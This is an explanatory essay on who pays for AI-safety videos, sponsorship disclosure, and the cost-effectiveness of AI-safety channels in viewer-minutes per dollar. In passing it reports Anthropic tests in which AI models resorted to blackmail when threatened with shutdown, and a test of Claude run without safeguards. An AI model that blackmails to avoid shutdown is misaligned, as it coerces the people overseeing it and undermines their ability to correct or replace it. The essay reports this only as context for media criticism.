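In *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticizes the episode along with videos by Kurzgesagt and the science presenter Kyle Hill. According to Brown's source list, Green also quoted an AI company's chief executive on how poorly people understand AI systems, described a test in which Anthropic's Claude ran without its safeguards, and compared AI with nuclear technology. Brown objects that this comparison makes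 AI look uniquely fast. Physicists announced nuclear fission in January 1939 and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years later, whereas neural networks go back to the 1940s. The objection depends on the starting date, because AI's progress looks much quicker when measured from the first large language models.

ControlAI's involvement was not a secret. The video's description encouraged viewers to sign up for the group's tools for pressuring politicians, and by early December 2025 critics were openly discussing who had paid. They objected to the kind of deal. A normal sponsor buys a slot in a video that the channel would have made anyway, but in this case, according to fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), "The video itself is the advertisement."

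SciShow had made a similar arrangement before. In the description of *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, SciShow discloses that it produced the video "in partnership with the Future of Life Institute" and links to the institute's website. That disclosure is honest, but viewers can't tell from "partnership" whether the institute paid SciShow, chose the subject or saw the script.

The most specific charge against Green, made in the published essay, is that he read out the Statement on AI Risk almost verbatim but dropped the word "extinction". The statement is a single sentence that calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. But the blogger's rough notes, in the draft, suggest that Green paraphrased the first part of the sentence and quoted only the second. In the notes, Green says the signatories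 warn that "addressing the risk of AI", then announces a quotation, which starts at "should be a global priority".

If the notes are accurate, Green left out "extinction", as the blogger says, but in a paraphrase rather than a quotation. The paraphrase is still much weaker than the original sentence, because "the risk of AI" could mean lost jobs.

The blogger suggests that Green may have wanted to spare his viewers anxiety, been embarrassed, or hoped to worry them just enough to click through to ControlAI without asking many questions. The last motive would suit a sponsor, but ControlAI does not normally avoid the word. The page linked in the description used it three times, and the headline of the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, includes it. If ControlAI had dictated the script, it would probably have kept the word in.

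ControlAI did help to write a film by Rational Animations. The studio's *RA x ControlAI video* discloses that one of the studio's writers, Arthur Frost, wrote the script with ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and that ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds. The makers say that the film argues for a significant extinction risk, so the absence of the word "extinction" from the SciShow episode is weak evidence that Green's team had the final say there.

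The critics also make mistakes. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the Statement on AI Risk and won Nobel Prizes the following year. But the blogger says that Green confused that statement with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and that only the latter has several Nobel laureates behind it. The Red Lines text is longer and lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The blogger also calls it the original, although it came out more than two years later. Brown's complaint that SciShow left out the Red Lines text is stronger, because many more laureates signed it and viewers would have learned about harms that are already happening.

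In an April 2026 statement to The Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Green wrote that he took all these points of view seriously. He added "Me, personally, I dunno" before leaning towards the view that extinction is a silly idea. According to *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, a summary of a video he appears in, he worries less about superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling the recommendation systems and chatbots through which billions of people understand the world.

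The host of a scripted programme isn't necessarily giving his own view, but someone who watched "We've Lost Control of AI" because they trust Green would probably be surprised by how doubtful he is. Neither critic reports hearing that doubt in the episode.

### Hossenfelder's offer and the price of optimism

The title of Hossenfelder's video of 5 September 2026, translated back from Huxiu's Chinese, is roughly "Someone paid me to tell you that AI will kill us". Second-hand accounts disagree about who approached her and whether the offer came with a script. According to Huxiu, a lobbying group that would not reveal its funder offered her a high fee and a finished script, which specified the papers to cite, the warnings to repeat and how frightened she should look, and left her little room for changes. Huxiu doesn't name the group, so its account can't be compared with hers.

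The disputed script matters because a presenter paid to cover a suggested topic can still disagree with the sponsor, whereas one who follows a script is performing the sponsor's words and facial expressions without the audience knowing. If Huxiu's version is right, this is the most blatant attempt to control a science presenter in the dispute. But Hossenfelder refused, so there is no video to check for distortion.

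Brown also refused when ControlAI approached him about a collaboration. He looked into the group and disliked what he found. In the remarks the blogger quotes, he doesn't mention a script.

Hossenfelder's wider complaint was that both sides buy opinions and that most of the deals stay hidden. The evidence for this is better on the industry's side. Huxiu, drawing on WIRED's reporting, says that Build American AI offered TikTok creators with mid-sized followings $5,000 per video and supplied scripts telling viewers that AI safety regulation would make America lose the technology race. At that price, the monthly budget of the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would buy 20 videos.

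Build American AI's money comes from Leading the Future, a political action committee that claims more than $140 million in donations and pledges and had $51 million in cash in April 2026. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no organisational tie to the committee and had given it no money. Most of the $140 million is for politics in general, so, like Weiss-Blatt's billions, it is not a video budget. In the passage that Pixel Envy quotes, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, complains of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" but does not mention his own campaign's payments to creators.

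Model Republic had to infer the payments behind the industry-friendly posts it traced on X. The table compares what is public about four arrangements.

| Payer and work | What the creator received | Who wrote the words | What viewers could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, SciShow episode | Not published | Not published | Green recommended ControlAI, and the description promoted its tools |
| ControlAI, Rational Animations film | Unclear whether ControlAI paid | The studio's writer with ControlAI's founder | The studio described the joint work in a post about the film |
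| Future of Life Institute, Protect What's Human | A fee for each post | Creators, within a common framework | The institute announced the campaign; labels on individual posts not reported |
| Build American AI, TikTok videos | $5,000 a video | The campaign | Not reported |

The safety groups do somewhat better on disclosure in this comparison, mainly because of Rational Animations. Viewers need to know who ultimately supplied the money, among other things, to judge such an arrangement, and they don't get all of this information in any of the four cases. ControlAI doesn't have to name its American donors.

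### Extinction and present harms

Hickok puts only part of the blame on the people who warn of extinction. She told The Washington Post, in the same April 2026 report, that money going to both camps has polarised the field, so policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. In her view, this undermines policy just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. An official who dismisses AI safety as a partisan cause may ignore warnings about biased policing software as well as warnings about superintelligence.

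Other critics think AI companies benefit directly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that the AI industry floods the public with potential future risks, whereas the tobacco industry spread doubt. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also says the industry itself imposed the extinction story. The blogger at fromjason.xyz adds that ControlAI is lobbying for advanced AI to be licensed, and that this would end open-source models, whose makers compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

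Miotti answered several of these points in *Superintelligent AI: Cutting Through the Noise*, a 2026 interview with a science YouTuber called Dave. He agreed that companies exaggerate how powerful their products are, but argued that anyone who takes the extinction risk seriously will want to stop them from building superintelligence, which would lower the companies' value. He said that if Apple started a nuclear weapons programme, nobody would dismiss it as hype for the next iPhone. This is a good reply to the charge that ControlAI serves the companies' interests, but it doesn't address the worry about open-source models, because a ban would bind their makers too.

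Sacks thinks the warnings hurt American AI companies, while Kayser-Bril thinks they are the companies' best defence. The money behind Leading the Future suggests that a large part of the industry agrees with Sacks. Anthropic may be an exception, since the industry's political committees accuse AI safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, denies that advocates warn about AI to help AI companies, but concedes that many in the movement risk being "too cozy" with them.

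On crowding out, Miotti told Dave that other harms are real, that people can work on more than one problem, and that only the companies gain when campaigners fight each other. Yet ControlAI campaigns only about extinction. A campaign can reasonably specialise and leave other harms to other groups, but this is harder to defend when the campaign pays for an episode of a general science programme, whose viewers may not see another about AI for months. Brown accuses SciShow of playing down problems that are more "practical and visible", and his sources include lawsuits over chatbots and teenage suicides.

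### Evidence that payment changed a video

Script drafts with the sponsor's edits marked would show whether payment changed a video. A contract giving the sponsor the right to approve the script would show only that it could have. Neither ControlAI nor SciShow has published a contract or drafts for "We've Lost Control of AI", so the only evidence available for Green is a comparison of what he says with and without a sponsor.

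Green's unsponsored work offers evidence for both sides. He says the interviews on his personal channel were unsponsored, and they included an hour with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and conversations with Bernie Sanders and critics of AI hype. He was evidently willing to give the extinction argument a long hearing without being paid. Brown even calls one AI video on Green's own channel "MUCH worse than the SciShow one" in a source list. On the other hand, Green's unsponsored work gave viewers a wider range of opinion than the sponsored episode seems to have done, and the episode's warning was more confident than his own stated view.

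The Rational Animations film is the only case with direct evidence that a partner influenced the wording. It doesn't show that the studio changed its mind, because Rational Animations had already been making films about AI risk for years. Donors funded the studio then too, so its earlier films can't show what it would have said without funding. Brown groups Kurzgesagt's 2024 film with the SciShow episode, but the Kurzgesagt film's named sponsor was Brilliant, and no public evidence links ControlAI to it.

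Payment can mislead an audience even when every video is sincere. Suppose a sponsor approaches twenty science presenters, of whom ten find the extinction argument convincing. Those ten accept and the others decline, so viewers see ten alarming videos and the presenters look unanimous. Hossenfelder and Brown are unusual in having made their refusals public. Build American AI pays for claims about losing a race, not for careful doubts about extinction, so its money doesn't restore the balance.

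Taking sponsors away would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. A channel that makes money from its content retitled the Species video, changing "blackmail" to "murder". Huxiu notes that in Anthropic's control runs, with no threat of shutdown and no conflict over goals, none of the models resorted to blackmail. A maker competing for clicks has reason to leave out that kind of detail, whether or not a donor is paying.

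Outside organisations have demonstrably influenced the videos' calls to action. Green ended by recommending ControlAI. Dave had also sent viewers to the group in an earlier video, although in the interview he said he didn't know his precise position and didn't say whether ControlAI had ever paid him. When Rational Animations released its film, one reader of *RA x ControlAI video* on the forum LessWrong praised the film but wished it had given a general overview of what people can do instead of asking them to join ControlAI. The reader thought that tying the film to one organisation made it more likely to betray viewers' trust later. Another reader agreed that a general ending would have aged better, then asked whether the objection was to ControlAI in particular.

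## How much viewing the money bought

The attention that donors' money buys is easier to measure than trust or changed minds. It is usually measured in viewer-minutes, each of which is one minute of video watched by one person. By the end of 2025, AI in Context's AI 2027 film had drawn about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar. Rational Animations, the largest known recipient of grants for videos mainly about AI, had drawn roughly 28. Much of the gap comes from comparing one hit with a whole catalogue. Estimates of what a viewer-minute is worth vary even more.

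### How Abramovitch and Chen counted

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund published what they believed was the first public comparison of AI safety channels by cost-effectiveness. They modelled it on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so donors can change the assumptions. They had an interest in the results because Manifund was already considering a fellowship for creators, but they published their calculations. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, received 59 comments, including some from creators who said the numbers were wrong.

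Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the length and view count of every video on a channel. He estimated viewing time by multiplying the two and assuming that the average viewer watched 33% of a video, a figure based on conversations with creators. If a creator sent him real watch data, he used that instead. He first guessed 50% for Species, but Drew Spartz told him that 30–35% was more realistic and sent him the raw numbers.

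He added up the cost of equipment, editing and people's time, then subtracted any income from advertising and sponsorship. He included unpaid time, valued at what the creator thought it would earn elsewhere, because otherwise a creator could look efficient simply by not drawing a salary.

To allow for differences between audiences and messages, he multiplied the minutes by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

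| Weight | What it measures | What scores 1 | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | How much it matters to reach the average viewer | A person picked at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity | How important the message is and how well a minute conveys it | An average minute of Robert Miles's AI safety videos | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the evaluator wants spread | Exactly the preferred message | −1 to 1 |

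An audience of only the US president might score a billion for quality. An evaluator who considers four minutes of a video worth one minute of Miles's videos gives it a fidelity score of 1/4. The alignment score explicitly depends on the evaluator's values. Someone who most wants viewers to change career, and values the message "pause AI" half as much, gives a video about pausing 0.5. A video that urges companies to build AI as fast as possible could score −1, so every minute watched counts as harm.

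In an invented example, a 12-minute video costs $4,000 and gets 100,000 views, and viewers watch a third of it on average. That makes 400,000 viewer-minutes. Weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.75 multiply to 1.5, which raises the total to 600,000 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, or 150 per dollar.

### The ranking

Abramovitch found that good channels produced around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, did best, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. He thought long podcasts and short clips did worse, although The Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast. He told a commenter that this claim about length was very weak because he had data on so few channels.

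In the comments, Michael Dickens re-ranked the channels by views per dollar. The middle column below shows his figures. The last column scales other ratios he published to the two results given as plain numbers in the discussion (about 32 for Miles and 18 for Trazzi's TikTok account), so most of its values are approximate. None of these figures include the quality weights or the later corrections.

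| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | about 350 |
| Species | 35 | about 340 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | about 240 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | about 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | about 140 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | about 55 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | about 28 |
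| Doom Debates | 1 | about 20 |
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 18 |

Trazzi's clips rank first by views and last by minutes, so the results depend heavily on the unit, even before any quality weighting. They also depend on whether revenue is subtracted from costs. The Cognitive Revolution earned back two thirds of its costs, so dividing by the full cost rather than the net cost would cut its score to a third. A podcast that broke even would have a net cost of zero and an infinite score. Abramovitch acknowledged that The Cognitive Revolution "somewhat breaks my formulas".

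He also worked out what a dollar would buy if a donor skipped the channels and paid for attention directly. A donor could pay people the world's average income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos, which buys 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about three cents for a view of 15 seconds, or 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans:

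120,000,000 × 0.5 minutes / $8,000,000 = 7.5 viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch rounds this to 8. The good channels' 150 to 300 includes quality weights, so the Super Bowl figure needs one too. He suggests an audience weight of 3 for American viewers, which gives 24 and leaves the good channels 6 to 12 times ahead. In the comments, though, he reasoned that the weight might be about 7, because average income in America is about seven times the world average. That raises the advertisement's figure to about 53 and shrinks the channels' advantage to between three and six times. The advantage would be larger if the advertising figures included the cost of making the advertisement.

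Newspaper articles may get about as much audience time per dollar as the better video channels. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in the press, reported 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before any weighting for quality. He based most of his reader numbers on circulation and thought they might be too high.

### Why Rational Animations came eighth

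Trazzi was surprised that Rational Animations ranked eighth, since it had the most views of any channel in the study. Abramovitch answered that the studio had spent more than everyone else combined. Rational Animations ranked eighth even without the quality weights, so they can't be the main reason for its low rank.

High spending is only part of the explanation, however. Rational Animations' typical video isn't unusually expensive, but it is watched for far less time. The studio's grants come to about $95,000 for each video it had released by April 2025, which is less than AI in Context spent on either of its first two films. At 28 viewer-minutes per dollar, the studio's average video collected about 2.7 million viewer-minutes, while the AI 2027 film had collected 84 million by December 2025. This comparison is harsh on the studio, because that film did much better than its makers expected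 and the studio's figure is an average across its catalogue.

Quality weights can still move the studio a long way. Abramovitch gave its audience a 4 and Miles's audience a 12. Suppose Rational Animations scores 0.5 for fidelity, near the top of what he gave anyone except Miles, and a perfect 1 for alignment:

| Audience weight | Rational Animations, quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
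| 1 (a random person) | 14 |
| 4 (Abramovitch's weight) | 56 |
| 12 (the weight he gave Miles) | 168 |

If the studio had Miles's audience weight, it would rank among the good channels. Miles's own figure rises from 32 to about 380 because his videos also set the standard for fidelity. As a result, two channels that bought almost the same amount of viewing per dollar have final figures that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

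The 12 came from an informal poll in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first. Abramovitch met roughly 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social evening, and the other four worked in AI safety. Trazzi pointed out that the poll suggests the people donors want to reach have watched Miles, but doesn't show that most of Miles's viewers are people donors want to reach. He also thought people named Miles first because Miles had been making these videos the longest and shows his face.

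Abramovitch replied that many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, a computer science channel with a young, technical audience. He added that the trading firm Jane Street pays millions to advertise to such audiences. A few people had also told him that Miles's videos had influenced their careers. These points make a reasonable case for a weight well above 4, but they don't show that it should be 12, and Abramovitch thought the right number might be higher.

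### What AI in Context paid for an hour of viewing

AI in Context is the channel for which outsiders can best check the arithmetic, because Messinger published both the costs and the watch time of its first two films. For the first:

1,400,000 hours × 60 / $160,000 = 525 viewer-minutes per dollar

| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
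| Total with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Hours watched by December 2025 | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |
| Cost per reading-equivalent hour, at 1/3 | $0.34 | $1.25 |
| Cost per reading-equivalent hour, at 1/300 | $34 | $125 |

(Messinger gives $0.39 an hour for the second film, slightly less than her rounded totals imply.)

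The last two rows apply her discount for watching instead of reading the 80,000 Hours website. The discount is uncertain by a factor of 100, which is much larger than the difference between the two films. She writes that even at 1/300, the cost is towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours accepts for its other programmes. She doesn't say whether this covers the second film, which cost more than three times as much per hour of viewing.

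Before it had this channel, 80,000 Hours reported that promoting some earlier videos to new audiences cost about 1/100 as much per extra hour of engagement as promoting its articles. If that ratio still holds, video is better value for money as long as an hour of viewing is worth more than 1/100 of an hour of reading. Messinger's range includes values above and below 1/100.

The September study used Floyd's lower total of $126,000 for the first film. With the December watch hours, that total would give about 667 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 525. The study's result was only about 350 because the film had been out for just two months. Its total watch time has since roughly doubled, at almost no extra cost to the channel.

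Staff time costs about $110,000 per film, and much of that time goes into the script. The first film took about nine weeks to make and the second about eleven. After a rest and a search for topics, the team spends three or four weeks writing. It looks for a story that can help explain technical points, and sends drafts to colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers. Messinger calls scripting the biggest bottleneck. Last-minute rewrites to both scripts forced the team to reshoot scenes and record extra narration.

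Filming takes two or three days in a rented studio with a director of photography, a lighting technician, a sound operator and assistants. Editing and launching the first film took about four and a half weeks. A round of editing can involve more than 200 comments, on anything from the pace of a cut to whether to refilm a section. Meanwhile, separate versions go to the graphics artists and outside reviewers.

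The second film got fewer viewer-minutes per dollar than the first almost entirely because people watched it for less than a third as many hours. The more expensive Bay Area shoot made little difference. In 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the post that launched the film, Messinger expected direct costs of 1 to 1.8 times those of the first, and they came to about 1.3 times. If they had matched the first film's, the second would have got 157 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 144.

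### "Writing Doom" and the cost of a prize-winner

Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film "Writing Doom", which Trazzi praised for its originality, seems to show that a much smaller budget can do about as well. It won a $20,000 grand prize from the Future of Life Institute and had 507,000 views when a commenter on the study put it through the same formula, assuming that viewers watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 / $20,000 = 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

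This is well below the result for AI in Context's first film and above the result for its second. But the prize isn't a measure of what the film cost, and the commenter didn't know whether it had covered Shepherd's expenses and time. Trazzi believed she had made the film for under $20,000, and perhaps under $10,000, which would raise the result to 456 or more. He had said in an earlier comment that including her time would give a larger amount.

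If the $10,000 budget excludes wages, the fair comparison is with AI in Context's direct costs. Counting only those costs, the AI 2027 film got about 1,700 viewer-minutes per dollar. If Shepherd's time and expenses together were worth $50,000, her film got 91 viewer-minutes per dollar.

The Future of Life Institute could also reasonably count all $50,000 of the contest's prizes, since it couldn't know in advance which entry would attract viewers. That gives 91 again, before adding any viewing of the other winning entries. Contests look cheap to a donor partly because the losing entrants pay for their own work.

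The commenter thought the film was better per minute at changing minds than the average AI safety video but unlikely to produce researchers. In Abramovitch's formula, that would mean a high fidelity score and perhaps a modest audience score, though nobody in the discussion offered numbers.

### Whether the hundredth minute counts as much as the first

The formula counts an hour watched by one person the same as a minute watched by each of 60 people. Dickens thought the formula badly overrated long videos. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, although the second option adds up to more viewer-minutes.

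Abramovitch said, though he wasn't sure, that he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. If every minute counted equally, 3.3 million hour-long viewers would match the 100 million. His answer makes an hour-long view worth about 17 to 20 two-minute views instead of 30, a discount he thought small enough to ignore. Dickens suggested measuring value by the logarithm of minutes watched. If value rises with log(1 + minutes), an hour-long view is worth only 3.7 two-minute views, and it would take about 27 million hour-long viewers to match the 100 million.

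Spartz proposed using advertisers' payments as evidence, since advertisers want viewers to act. He earned about $7 per thousand views on his longest video (40 minutes) and $4 on his shortest (10 minutes). Short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view. Advertisers, like Abramovitch, therefore seem to place little value on very short viewing, but the 40-minute video earned less than twice as much per view as the 10-minute one. Spartz attributed that difference to YouTube fitting more advertisements into longer videos, so it may be weak evidence of how the audience responds.

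Even with the right curve, one would need to know how many of a channel's views came from the same people, and Chen noted that they had no data on this. Fifty minutes of viewing across five videos might be one person watching all fifty or five people watching ten each, and under Dickens's rule these have very different values.

Other commenters objected to using minutes watched as a measure at all. One compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that he wanted the money to get people to think, change careers or write to governments, but defended viewing time as an imperfect substitute that he could collect data on.

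### Bought views and wrong numbers

Some podcasts in the study advertise their episodes, and Trazzi argued that this can distort their scores. Suppose a podcast buys all its views at three cents each, using Abramovitch's own price. If each buyer-supplied viewer watches 15 seconds, a dollar pays for about 8 viewer-minutes. But if the evaluator doesn't have the watch data and assumes that viewers saw 33% of an hour-long episode, the same dollar appears to buy

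0.33 × 60 / $0.03 = 660 viewer-minutes

and the podcast beats every channel in the study. Trazzi suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than one would expect from ordinary viewers.

Abramovitch replied that advertising is a legitimate way to spend money and already appears in a channel's costs. Chen agreed, though he accepted that viewers who come through advertisements are usually less engaged. Their answer holds for channels that supplied real watch data, but not where the study assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video. Trazzi reported that viewers watched an average of 12% of his own most popular podcasts.

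He also found errors in the data. The study listed 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. Three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war had about 12 million of those views, and the podcast had around 1 million. Abramovitch said he had meant to measure the whole channel and that this entry relied on estimates more than any other. In that case, the $500,000 budget he used would also have to include the cost of the films.

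The best-known correction is to the study's estimate of 18 viewer-minutes per dollar for Trazzi's TikTok clips. Trazzi had sent Abramovitch view counts instead of watch time, and the estimate based on them was too low by a factor of about ten. Using his own watch-time figures and a cost of $8,000 instead of the study's $24,000, he calculated 389 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch was willing to correct the minutes but rejected the cost figure. Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks, so at his own rate of $2,000 a week the work was worth $26,000, whether or not anyone had paid him. Trazzi recalculated using that cost and got 160. This seems the fairest of the three figures, since Abramovitch had also counted other creators' unpaid time as a cost.

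Trazzi called the 389 quality-adjusted, but the 18 it replaced was treated as plain viewer-minutes in the later exchange, so 389 is probably unadjusted too. The distinction matters because Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 to 16. Trazzi reviewed his ten most popular clips and settled on a weight of about 1. He had scored their fidelity at 0.9, then halved it to match Abramovitch's scale for podcasts. Neel Nanda, another commenter, had doubted that people scrolling through TikTok could take in so much. On Trazzi's most-viewed clip, 15.5% of 1.4 million viewers stayed to the end.

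Miles's correction was larger but got less attention. The study put his viewing at 31.6 million viewer-minutes and his cost at $1 million, because he had been making videos for about ten years. Miles reported 46.4 million minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. On those numbers, the study had understated his viewer-minutes per dollar by a factor of up to 14.8. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up. At a cost of $1 million, Miles's viewing figures give 46 viewer-minutes per dollar for his own channel, or 144 with Computerphile, whose production costs neither he nor the study counted.

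### The next dollar

Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas a donor needs to know how much viewing the next dollar will buy. AI in Context's first two films showed how much these can differ. In September 2025, before the second film came out, Messinger warned commenters not to predict the channel's future from one big success and to expect "a lot of regression to the mean". The second film brought in 144 viewer-minutes per dollar, 27% of the first film's figure as of December. That was better than most channels in the study, but a donor who had relied on the first film's figures would have been disappointed.

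Dickens proposed a statistical adjustment that would give more weight to a channel's average if it had published many videos. This would lower AI in Context's early score and barely change Miles's. The host of Doom Debates, which ranked near the bottom, objected instead that the method compares a new channel's start-up costs with the results of channels that have had years to grow, and so misses good early investments. Abramovitch preferred to judge channels on past results, because every creator could make a case for future growth.

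Another commenter noted that the list contains only channels that survived. An estimate of what an average new channel will achieve would also have to include channels that ran out of money and stopped, though a donor choosing among established creators can ignore them.

### Estimates since the study

Abramovitch wrote that his results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding, but they helped to start what became the Frame Fellowship. Mox's pitch for it, *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, promised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That is close to the average across channels in the study, but the average across all the money spent was much lower. Rational Animations spent more than half of the money and got about 28 viewer-minutes per dollar, so even if the other channels got 140, the overall average would be less than 84.

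Manifund's *Find funding fast* (2026) describes "marveling at the cost-effectiveness" of the videos and wanting a training programme for TikTok creators. In the uncorrected data, TikTok clips had produced the fewest minutes of viewing per dollar of anything in the study.

The fellowship's first cohort reached an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks, or about 27,000 per piece of content, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The fellowship's founder has not published the cohort's cost. In a separate proposal on Manifund, he projected 11 to 14 million views from 100 creators for $55,000, or 200 to 255 views per dollar. AI in Context's first film had received about 56 views per dollar by December 2025, but those views averaged more than nine minutes.

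The two AI in Context films have kept gaining viewers. If average watch time per view had not changed, their view counts when the channel announced its third film work out to about 590 and 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. The third film took longer to make, and by then the channel had hired its director full time, hired an operations associate, and contracted another editor and animator. The channel has not published costs or watch hours for the third film.

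Anyone who repeats the study will also need a new figure for the share of a video that people watch. *YouTube Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the social media analytics company Metricool, found that views of long videos had risen by 76% in a year while minutes watched rose by only 11%. If video lengths stayed the same, assuming that people still watch 33% of a video would overstate the newer viewing time by about 60%. Search Engine Journal cautions that Metricool doesn't say whether it tracked the same accounts in both years.

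No full update has appeared. Abramovitch had planned to extend the method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare videos with research and lobbying. In April 2026 someone asked about progress in the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), a question Trazzi had posted a week before the study came out. Chen pointed to the YouTube study and said Manifund was not preparing anything else of the kind. Chen had earlier suggested that such work is rare because few people can do it well, large funders have little reason to publish their own estimates, and evaluators in a small field will probably know the people whose work they rate poorly.

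A Berkeley economics student has proposed testing the quality weights on real viewers. The student requested $14,800, also on Manifund, to hold eight watch parties with ten people each, have three raters score samples from about 50 videos, and pay four experts to check the scoring. The study would compare YouTube's engagement figures with what viewers understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Eighty people in Berkeley wouldn't be representative of YouTube's audience, and testing them couldn't show how much more a student's attention is worth than a pensioner's.

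## Whether viewers became safety researchers

Donors who fund videos to recruit researchers want viewers to take up research careers, and viewing time is only a proxy for that. Nobody has published a count of people who became researchers because of videos made since 2022. The best evidence is that a small group of Rational Animations viewers took an introductory course in 2024 and did fairly well. Robert Miles's older explainers have a stronger reputation for recruiting people, but that reputation is based on conversations and one organiser's guess.

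### What would count as evidence

A video has produced a safety researcher if someone now does technical safety work who would not be doing it otherwise. It has also had an effect if it brought someone into the field sooner. One measure covers both cases:

researcher-years gained = years in the field with the video − years in the field without it

In a hypothetical example, a video leads one viewer who would have become a web developer to spend ten years on safety research instead, and leads ten other viewers to start safety research six months earlier than they would have. The first effect adds ten researcher-years and the second adds five. A researcher who loved the video but would have started at the same time without it adds nothing to the total.

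Nobody can observe how many years a person would have worked in AI safety without seeing the video. An experiment could estimate this by showing a film to one random group and not to another, but career changes are so rare that the groups would have to be enormous. Suppose 10 people in a million enter the field without seeing the film and 20 in a million enter after seeing it. With a million people in each group, the expected difference is 10 people, with a standard deviation of about √(10 + 20) ≈ 5.5. An experiment of that size could easily fail to find a statistically significant effect even if the film doubled the rate.

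The practical alternative is to ask researchers how they got into the field, but people forget. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) describes a follow-up survey of 125 people who had applied to BlueDot Impact's courses in the previous three months and given LinkedIn as their source. Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen someone else's post, 15 had seen an advertisement or one of BlueDot's own posts, six had come through LinkedIn in some other way, and four couldn't remember. "YouTube" would be at least as vague an answer as "LinkedIn", and a researcher might have to remember a video from five years ago.

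Most people also have several influences, and which ones they credit depends on how the question is worded. In *EA Survey 2022*, which covered people involved in effective altruism, 13.5% of respondents had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, while 58.0% said 80,000 Hours was one of the things that had been important in getting them involved. A video's influence could also look much smaller on one of these questions than on the other.

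Funders can still count the same researcher more than once when they ask what would have happened without their money. Suppose a student saw a video, took a course and had a mentor, and would have given up if any one of them had been missing. The funder of each can truthfully say that the field would have one fewer researcher without its money. If all three count that researcher, their combined total is three instead of one.

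Viewers also need time to become researchers. Someone with technical skills who saw AI in Context's first film in July 2025 and moved quickly could have taken a course that autumn, joined MATS in summer 2026 and started looking for a job afterwards. A first-year undergraduate would need years longer. A survey of working researchers in 2026 therefore mostly captures the effects of older videos.

### What the surveys asked

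Organisations that train safety researchers survey them often, but mostly about the training. A more useful question is what they would have done without it. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024) reports that MATS asked scholars at the start of the programme to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Eight of the 63 scholars said they would have done mentored alignment research anyway. Others said they would have taken technical jobs outside safety, studied or done research alone.

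The previous cohort gave similar answers. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Drew, Gil, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 17 scholars answered an optional question about how useful their summer would have been without the programme. Nine said somewhat less useful and eight said much less useful. The scholars who chose to answer were probably more satisfied than those who didn't.

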